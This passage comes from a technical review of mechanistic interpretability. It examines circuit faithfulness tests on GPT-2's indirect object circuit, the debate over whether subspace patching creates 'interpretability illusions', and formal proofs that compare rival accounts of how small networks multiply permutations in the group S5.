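Wang and colleagues proposed another approach, the completeness test. The researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares their scores. If the proposed circuit contains only the main head, removing that head leaves the circuit with a score of 0 and the model with 2.8, and the gap shows that the circuit is missing something. If the circuit contains both heads, removing the main head leaves the circuit and the model with the same score of 2.8.

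A group of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues found small gaps for the subsets they drew at random or chose by type of head. When they searched for subsets that maximized the gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The first paper on the circuit already contained strong evidence that the circuit was incomplete.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, though ablating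 them still left a small, noticeable change. A small effect from ablation therefore deserves more attention than its size suggests.

A network can also compensate for an ablation without having a backup component. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed to two negative heads. If such a head normally lowers the logit difference by 1.5, but lowers it by only 0.5 after the ablation, it contributes 1.0 to the repair without taking over the name movers' function. Researchers therefore need to show what a head does after the ablation before calling it a backup, because a recovered score alone doesn't show this.

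### Later tests of the same circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness measurement with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they took replacement activations from single prompts rather than averages, and fell again when they ablated heads at every token position.

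None of these changes is obviously wrong, and the test by connections arguably matches the original claim best. Seven earlier studies of this kind each used a different combination of choices. Miller and colleagues point out that a score above 100% would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests of three properties:

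- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allowed the share to be up to ten percentage points away from half.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection should do more damage than removing a randomly added one that presumably does nothing.

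Two circuits compiled into a network by hand passed all three tests. The indirect object circuit failed all three, and removing about 20% of its connections made it only slightly less faithful. It was still more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The circuit clearly picks out something real, but it includes connections that the task doesn't need and leaves out parts that carry relevant information.

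The common practice of judging a circuit by how much damage its removal does can give odd results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from similar prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, which would imply that the circuit matters more than the model containing it.

The circuit failed in a more informative way on prompts that the model got wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. The circuit gave the model's answer on 99.3% of the prompts the model got right, but only 14.2% of those it got wrong. Because the model rarely errs, this failure barely changes the average score.

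Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to add to the circuit. With 63 additions, each a head at a particular position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, while its agreement on correct answers fell to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

They also found out what some of the added heads contribute. In the prompts whose errors the larger circuit had reproduced, they replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, so that "bone", for example, became "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of 137 cases. The three-step algorithm uses only names, so it doesn't explain why the object matters. The intervention therefore settled that the original algorithm is incomplete, at least on these prompts. The name movers and the S-inhibition heads may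 still do what Wang and colleagues claimed, because many of the errors pass through those same heads, which receive a distorted signal and then copy the wrong name.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested whether the better of two circuits at least scores better on faithfulness. The team compared circuits of equal size, including the published indirect object circuit and variants of it with some connections exchanged. They called a circuit better if it gave the model's answer more often on new prompts. When the replacements were average activations, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 33.9% of the comparisons between the published circuit and a variant. When the replacements were activations from other prompts, this happened in 4.4% of the comparisons, and the circuits in those cases were nearly tied.

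The contrast comes partly from the study's design. Geng and colleagues used replacements from other prompts to measure which circuit was better, so a faithfulness score that uses the same replacements has an advantage. The study shows that the choice of ablation can reverse a ranking, but it does not provide a standard for judging circuits that is independent of ablation.

### How much a failed or passed test proves

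A failed test counts against three claims taken together: that the network runs the algorithm, that it does so in the proposed places, and that the intervention left the rest of the network in a state where those parts could work as usual. Defenders of an explanation can fairly ask which claim was wrong, and Geng and colleagues give them some support. In 100 cases where faithfulness had persistently ranked the worse of two circuits higher, they restored some of the model's original signals outside both circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases. The search made up to 50 attempts per case, which gave it many chances to succeed, but a restoration also had to work on prompts the search had not used.

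It is hard to blame the ablation method when an explanation fails under several reasonable ablations and a rival that makes a different prediction succeeds under all of them. Failure under a single ablation is weaker evidence against the explanation, particularly when the ablation replaces an activation with zero or when the intervention changes only part of an activation, a technique that is itself disputed.

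Passing a test rules out only the competing interpretations that predicted a different result. In the dispute over group multiplication, for instance, some interventions could not distinguish between the competing interpretations. Similarly, a high faithfulness score is weak evidence because many circuits can achieve one. Wang and colleagues' successful prediction about repeated names is stronger evidence, because an interpretation without an elimination step gives no reason to expect the model's error rate to rise from 0.7% to 23%.

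Since reasonable choices can change the verdict, rivals have to agree on four of them before they see any results.

The teams need to say which prompts the explanation covers. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit scored consistently higher on sentences with the names in BABA order than in ABBA order. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people had a slightly positive faithfulness score on those sentences and a clearly negative one on sentences with three. The teams should also decide whether the explanation has to cover the model's errors.

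In an ablation experiment, the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on what replaces the removed activations. When a model has to complete a sentence with a name, replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If the activations are set to zero instead, that information is lost, and the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name.

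Miller and colleagues show how the choice of ablation can create a dispute where there is no real disagreement. They studied a tiny hand-compiled transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection is essential. Replacing the information with that from another input changes nothing, so the connection is unnecessary. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and given lower scores to three search algorithms that used replacements from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues instead compared the algorithms with the circuit for that type of replacement, and had them all ablate connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

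A circuit's score can depend on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives a recovery of 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave a higher figure for the indirect object circuit, and that recovery on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Researchers should score an explanation of how a model handles individual sentences on individual sentences, and report the spread as well as the average.

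**Threshold.** The teams have to state what score would make each of them abandon its interpretation, and they should usually set both a lower and an upper limit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies Wang and colleagues' criteria to a circuit that learns from examples in the prompt, reports that 189 heads on their own outperformed the intact model. On one kind of label, the circuit's margin for the right answer was 0.89, compared with the model's 0.55. The circuit would easily pass a rule that it must recover at least 80% of the model's margin, but it would fail a rule that it must come within 20% of that margin, because it is about 62% higher.

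## What happens when the intervention itself is disputed?

An experiment can decide between two interpretations only if both sides accept the intervention. In 2023 and 2024, two groups used subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation, to study the same model on the same task. They got nearly the same measurements but disagreed about whether the result was an illusion or a discovery.

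### Patching along a direction

Replacing a layer's whole activation changes everything the layer carries. If a feature lies along one direction in activation space, a researcher can change the activation along that direction only.

A direction v is a list of weights, one per neuron, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results gives the activation's projection on v. The patch replaces this projection with its value from another run, called the source run:

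patched activation = original activation + (source projection − original projection) × v.

Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it. DAS adjusts the direction in small steps until the patched outputs are as close as possible to those the proposed algorithm predicts. It can also learn a subspace made up of several directions, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to learn how many are needed.

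In the original experiments, DAS found perfect matches for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another). But the representation of entailment turned out to consist of smaller parts that encoded which words were present, so even a perfect match did not fully establish what the representation meant.

DAS chooses a direction because it produces the predicted output, so the network may not have been using that direction already. The same limitation applies to any learned map.

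### A patch that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that copies its input. On input x, its three hidden neurons take the values (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

Neuron 1 is disconnected. It carries x, but its output weight is 0, so changing the neuron has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant. It stays at 0 for every input, but setting it to another value would change the output. Only neuron 3 carries x to the output.

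Suppose a researcher patches from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0). Scaled to length 1, this direction is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The projection is 5/√2 in the source run and 1/√2 in the original run, so the patch adds

(5/√2 − 1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) = (2, 2, 0).

The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would expect this output after replacing x, although the patch did not change neuron 3.

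| Direction of the patch | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 only, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 only, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 only, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The mixture (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture works because neuron 1 differs between the two runs and neuron 2 can affect the output, and neither neuron is enough alone. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because a researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network uses (1, 1, 0) to carry x.

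### The evidence from language models

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. There, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions gets less attention from the later name mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found that the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, contributed little.

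Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should push the model towards the wrong name. Their main score was the percentage decrease in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A decrease of more than 100% means that the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

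The researchers also checked how far each direction depended on a disconnected part, one that has no effect on later computation. The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. They removed this part of the learned direction and patched along what remained. In the residual stream, where no direction is disconnected from everything that follows, they removed the part that had no effect on the name movers.

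| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

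Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of that direction. The residual direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and further checks showed that the S-inhibition heads wrote the position signal to it. Makelov and colleagues concluded that DAS can find both real and illusory directions.

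The MLP layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel. The toy network can also be described this way. Patching along (1, −1, 0) gives the state (3, −2, 1) and the output −3, which lowers the output by 4, whereas patching along (1, 1, 0) raised it by 4. Replacing the whole activation changes both signals at once, so their effects cancel and the output doesn't reveal them.

Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but think it unlikely because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. Their theory also predicts a direction of this kind in every MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a circuit, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs were taking part. Finally, the effect doesn't seem to depend on what the MLP has learned. When they trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output,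 the logit difference fell even further than before.

A similar pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. This may explain why a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP's output weights, works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. The edit can activate a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

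### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search (DAS), disputed Makelov et al.'s test, their evidence and the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

They began by applying the test to neuron 3 of the toy network, which both sides regard as faithful. Its direction also has a disconnected part:

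(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

A change along (0, −0.4, 0.8) has no effect, because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When Wu and colleagues patched along the remainder alone, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct direction.

This number depends on the length of the remainder. The original code rescales the remainder to length 1, which removes the loss, because patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 brings the output to 5. Wu and colleagues note the rescaling but claim that it would make the loss even larger. The remainder of (1, 1, 0) points in the same direction, so with rescaling this supposedly illusory direction passes the test too. Without rescaling, both fail, with outputs of 1.8 for neuron 3 and 2.6 for (1, 1, 0). The test cannot separate them in either case, which supports the objection for the toy network. The objection is less damaging for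 GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

Their broader argument is that a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, because inputs cause activations to vary in many directions and there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues agree that the pattern in MLPs will be common, but they reject the word "illusion" because they see the pattern as a fact about how networks represent information.

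They also argue that the toy network has more than one correct description, since its calculation can be written as x − x + x, with (1, 1, 0) carrying one of the copies of x. Causal abstraction does not determine which description is the real one. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the coordinates gives (1, 1, 0) the role of neuron 3. In a real transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues regard these as separate parts because different components appear to do different jobs.

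Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions. In their own work on the language model Alpaca, DAS had matched the proposed algorithm on about 85% of swaps, so they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. They also think the logit score exaggerates a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%, but the prediction stays the same.

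That example is far from GPT-2, where the average logit difference of about 3.5 means that the model favours the right name by 33 to 1. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that a single component should not be expected to change the prediction, because four heads write the position signal. The low accuracy therefore does not show that the effect is negligible.

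The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. An algorithm that always returns the second fact's answer would fit the results just as well, and the direction might not work for any other fact. The position experiment does not have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

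When Wu and colleagues repeated the position experiment, they measured 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names and that attention in layer 8 supplies most of it. The two groups therefore agree about where the signal mainly comes from, and they had also commented on each other's drafts. In their reply, Wu and colleagues praise the original paper for showing that these geometric relationships need careful thought, and they welcome measures other than accuracy.

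### How much of the effect comes from training the direction?

The residual direction in the GPT-2 table had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, which seems odd because the stream contains that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied this kind of excess by comparing learned directions with a patch of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there.

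They proved that when a state is split into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state. In the toy network the sum is exact. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the output by 4, patching (1, −1, 0) changes it by −4, and patching neuron 3 changes it by 4, for a total of 4. One direction's effect can exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

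A network can therefore contain directions with very large effects. In the toy network, the strongest direction lies halfway between the direction in which the state changes, (1, 0, 1), and the output weights, (0, 2, 1). By Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, patching along it raises the output from 1 to about 9.3, while replacing the whole state raises it only to 5. DAS usually trains on a loss that falls as the new answer becomes more probable, so it tends to favour such directions.

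Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, DAS with the usual loss produced a larger effect than the whole-state effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the whole-state effect, the result was typically within about 3% of it. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

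In the six smallest models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, where a location is one region of the sentence at one layer. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched a second region. These cases most resemble the illusion. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 4% of the change caused by replacing the whole input.

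When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept later attention weights at their original values, about three quarters of the summed effect at these 4,300 locations disappeared. A learned patch can apparently work by making later heads attend to a position that would otherwise get little attention.

The findings also change how to interpret some published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating features, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to excess effect rather than better localisation. They are more cautious about a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% at a place where whole-state patching must score exactly 100%. When they repeated the test, they got 114.7%, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess may be noise.

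The problem remains with accuracy, the metric Wu and colleagues prefer. DAS was also significantly more accurate than the whole-state patch at 8,800 of the 16,489 locations. Where both methods get every example right, accuracy cannot measure the excess.

Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their comparison doesn't settle whether such effects are illusions. It measures the size of an effect, whereas Makelov and colleagues define the illusion by how the effect arises, so the two standards can give different results. In the toy network, (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as the whole state, so it passes the comparison. In GPT-2, the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated as faithful shows an excess in the comparison.

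### What counts as the network's own mechanism?

Later results help with the empirical part of the disagreement. Overfitting to particular examples does not explain the excess in general, because the excess persisted on new sentence templates for the indirect object task. As Makelov and colleagues predicted, directions that work where the whole state does not are common, but they are usually weak. Nobody has established whether ordinary inputs can ever activate the dormant pathways. If some can, the network has a real route that the test prompts did not reveal; otherwise, the route exists only under intervention.

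The groups also disagree about which states of the network an explanation should cover. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from the network's normal states into harmless ones, which later computation ignores, and "pernicious" ones, which produce the expected behaviour through a hidden pathway. In the toy network, (5, 0, 1) is harmless and (3, 2, 1) is pernicious, and no input produces either state. But both sides accept patching neuron 3, which results in (1, 0, 5), and no input produces that state either. An intervention is therefore not invalid merely because it creates an unnatural state.

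A researcher needs some idea of the true mechanism before calling one unnatural state legitimate and another pernicious. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) identifies this as a central obstacle, because in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Makelov and colleagues take the mechanism to be what the network's components do in normal operation. On this view, an MLP whose total contribution is negligible has no significant role in the task. Wu and colleagues count a direction that controls the output under intervention as part of the network's causal structure, even if another direction normally cancels its effect, and they don't give the original components priority. Whole-state patching cannot decide between these views because it measures only the net effect, which is the same whether two signals cancel or there is no signal at all.

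The intended use of the explanation matters here too. Someone who wants to know how a model produces its ordinary answers should give little weight to a pathway that is dormant until a patch activates it. Such a pathway may still be useful for changing the model, and Makelov and colleagues accept that using one is legitimate when the aim is to edit a fact. But Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit meant to make a model safer might suppress a harmful behaviour through a dormant pathway while leaving the original pathway in place. They have not tested whether this happens.

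## Can a formal proof decide between two explanations?

A mathematical proof about a network's accuracy involves no intervention, so rival teams cannot blame the result on a bad intervention. Researchers have used such proofs to compare competing explanations of how small networks multiply elements of a group.

### The task and the first account

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One element must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The dispute centres on the group S5, whose elements are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects in five places. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and the order matters. If someone swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, the object that began in place 1 ends in place 3. If they do the swaps in the reverse order, it ends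 in place 2.

The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and scores each of the 120 possible products. The right answer is ab, which means applying b first and then a. Each neuron in the single hidden layer adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. If the sum is negative, the neuron replaces it with zero, an operation called ReLU. It then raises or lowers the 120 scores in proportion to the result.

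Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network does this by multiplying matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. The sign representation of S5 assigns 1 to rearrangements made by an even number of swaps and −1 to those made by an odd number. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices.

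On this account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for a and b.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and uses the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, as the score.

The trace is largest for the element that changes nothing. Applying ab and then undoing c changes nothing only if c equals ab, so the right answer gets the highest score. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects left in place, minus 1. The right answer leaves all five objects in place and scores 4, while an answer that misplaces two objects scores 2.

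In their main network, Chughtai and colleagues found that the scores correlated at 0.767 with the traces of the standard representation, at 0.509 with those of the sign representation, and at zero with those of the rest. Together, the traces of the first two explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only that part of the scores cut the test loss by 70%, and a lower loss means the network gives more probability to right answers. They also reported that the input and output weights stored the matrices of these two representations, that they could extract the matrix for ab from the hidden neurons, and that ablations confirmed the account.

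### The rival account: counting shared cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this setup, trained 128 networks on S5, and reached a different conclusion. Their account relies on subgroups, which are subsets that are themselves groups. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S5 that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same rearrangement produces a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 sets of this kind, one for each combination of starting and final place.

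One of their examples is a neuron that detects whether ab belongs to that coset. Suppose b moves the object in place 5 to place i, and a moves the object in place j to place 1. Then ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron receives 6 − 2j from a and 2i − 6 from b, so the sum is

(6 − 2j) + (2i − 6) = 2(i − j).

This is zero when ab is in the coset. Because of the ReLU, the neuron is active only when i is greater than j, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed for when i is less than j. If either neuron is active, ab is not in the coset, and the network lowers the scores of all the answers in that coset. Other neurons rule out other cosets until one answer is left.

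Stander and colleagues found that, for more than 99% of the neurons, the values reaching the neuron clustered by the cosets of some subgroup, usually with almost no variation inside a coset. When they removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern, accuracy fell in only two of the 128 networks, to 99% and 98%.

The two accounts predict nearly the same scores. Two rearrangements share one of the 25 cosets for every object they move to the same place. The number of cosets that c shares with ab is therefore one more than the trace in the standard representation. The correlations Chughtai and colleagues found support both accounts equally well, and only evidence about the network's internals can distinguish them.

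Stander and colleagues could not replicate that part of the earlier evidence. They found no sign that the weights served as lookup tables for representation matrices, or that the hidden layer multiplied them, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They did not repeat all of the earlier ablations. They also reported patterns that the matrix account does not predict. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with about zero for neurons tied only to subgroups of the same type.

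### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy, but this takes too long for all but the smallest networks. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible, for instance by showing that the network must treat many inputs alike. This compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something open, the proof must allow for the worst case, so important gaps in the explanation lower the guaranteed minimum.

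Gross and colleagues tried formal proofs on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, and copy the number they attend to most. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees.

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
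|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the division into attention, copying and a direct path | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee drops far more because the full explanation ignores small irregularities in the network. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely, so the method can be used to compare rival explanations.

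### A third account of the same networks

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the S5 dispute and also found a structure in the networks that both earlier teams had missed. The first author is not the Wu who defended distributed alignment search.

The standard representation is easiest to picture for S4, the group of rearrangements of four objects. Its matrices rotate or reflect a tetrahedron, and each one rearranges the four corners. S5 works the same way with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron compares the positions of two of these points along a fixed direction. In the coset neuron described above, a contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on j, and these numbers can be read as the positions of the five points along that direction. b contributes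 the same positions with the sign reversed.

A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and all 25 use the same direction. The coset account requires only that each neuron's two inputs cancel at the right times, so it would allow each neuron to use different numbers. The shared direction makes it possible to calculate the scores exactly.

Suppose both inputs leave every object in place, and each neuron lowers the scores of the answers in its coset by exactly its activation. The wrong answer that swaps the objects in places 1 and 2 moves the object in place 2 to place 1, and the neuron for that coset has an activation of 2(2 − 1) = 2. The other four neurons that could lower this answer's score are inactive, so its score falls by 2. The right answer's score doesn't change, and every other wrong answer's score falls by at least 2, so the right answer has a margin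 of 2. Since the neurons all use the same five positions, the margin is also 2 for each of the 14,400 pairs of inputs.

The proof uses this regularity in four steps:

1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin M by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates an upper bound L on how much of this margin the differences between the real and idealised networks could remove.
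4. It counts the pairs for which M is greater than L. The real network must get these right, so their share is the proven accuracy.

L is the largest error in a wrong answer's score plus the amount by which the right answer's score falls short. If M is 2 and these errors are at most 0.7 and 0.9, then L is 1.6, which is less than M, so the program certifies the pair. If the errors could be as large as 1.2 and 0.9, then L is 2.1 and the pair does not count, even if the network gets it right.

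For the new account, one run of the idealised network is enough to find the margin for every pair. The program also checks the claimed structure, so a false explanation can lead to a low guarantee but never to one above the network's true accuracy.

### What the proofs established

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, each with 128 hidden neurons, and ran the proofs on all of them.

| Basis of the proof | Mean proven accuracy | Mean time |
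|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| New account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| New account, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new account gave nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The two averages in the table imply that the new account proved almost nothing about the 45 networks it does not fit, either because the neurons did not share a direction or because some pairs of points had no neuron.

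Wu and colleagues discovered these exceptions because the proofs failed, which is a point in favour of the method. But it also means they chose the 55 networks after seeing where the account failed, so the figure of 50.4% better measures how well the account describes networks trained this way.

The coset account failed because it is not specific enough. It requires the output weights to be lower for answers inside a coset than for those outside, but does not specify how much lower. It also omits the bias, a fixed amount that these networks add to each score. Wu and colleagues trained further networks without a bias, but the guarantee was still 0%. They proved that the coset account would ensure perfect accuracy under some extra conditions, but the trained networks did not match them closely.

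They do not report a separate guarantee for the matrix account. That account does not explain how neurons that only add numbers and apply a ReLU could multiply matrices, so it offers little for a proof to use.

The saving in time was modest, about a factor of three, and excludes the time needed to find the explanation. For each network, Wu and colleagues ran an automated search several times and kept the explanation that gave the highest guarantee. Selecting the best result cannot make a guarantee false, but leaving out the search time makes the comparison with brute force look more favorable.

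### How the new account absorbs the old ones

Both earlier teams had described the individual neurons correctly. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that each neuron uses one irreducible representation, and Stander and colleagues had noticed that its inputs are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that an input has both properties exactly when it has the form their account requires. All 100 networks, including those the new account fails to explain, showed both properties. The three accounts differ mainly on how the neurons work together.

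In the S5 example, the new circuit looks like a completed version of the coset account because its neurons still rule out cosets. But cosets alone do not explain why each neuron uses a single representation. Values that are constant on cosets usually mix several representations, so the coset account would also allow neurons that these networks never learn.

The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S5 much more often than the sign-standard representation, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had found even though both representations use 4×4 matrices. The smallest set of points that the standard representation permutes has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. For the sign-standard representation, the smallest set has ten members, so the circuit needs 10² = 100. Across all the representations of S5, networks more often learn those with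 smaller sets. Wu and colleagues did not predict this pattern in advance, but the data came from another team and neither earlier account explained them.

Wu and colleagues found further support for the account when they replaced a network's weights with the idealised ones. This always lowered the loss in the networks that the account fits, so the parts of the weights that the account leaves out seem to be noise that harms performance.

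Later theoretical work supports part of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group and with probability one over the random starting weights, training leads each neuron to settle on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). The neuron's input and output weights also become aligned in the way that Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes that the network trains on every pair of inputs and that its neurons square their inputs, whereas the disputed networks use ReLU and were trained on only some of the pairs. The paper fully describes how the neurons combine only for groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, which excludes S5.

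### The coset interventions on a group without cosets

Stander and colleagues also tested their account with a series of interventions and took the results as confirmation. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group formed by this addition has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero. It therefore has no useful cosets, so these networks cannot be running the coset algorithm. Each figure is an average over 128 networks.

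| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

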